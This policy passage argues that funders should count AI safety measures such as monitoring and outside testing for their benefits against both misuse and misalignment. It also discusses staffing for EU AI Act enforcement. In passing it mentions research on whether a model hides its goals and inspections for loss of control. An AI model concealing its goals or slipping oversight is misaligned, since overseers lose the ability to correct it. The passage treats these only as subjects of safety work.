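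Incident reporting, outside testing and monitoring can all reduce harm from both misuse and misalignment, so a funder should add the two benefits together. For example, a monitoring programme that saved 2,000 life-years from misuse and 3,000 from misalignment would be better than an equally expensive programme that saved 4,000 from misalignment alone, even though it would rank second on a list that counted only misalignment.

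Once the best shared measures are funded, budgets still force a choice between the two problems. Some measures address almost only one of them, such as removing the nudify apps teenagers use to make fake pictures of classmates, or studying whether a model hides its goals. Staff time is limited too, and an inspector who spends the week checking a developer's tests for loss of control can't spend it on the same company's image generator. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter want 200 people to enforce the AI Act's rules, with 100 of them in the AI safety unit.
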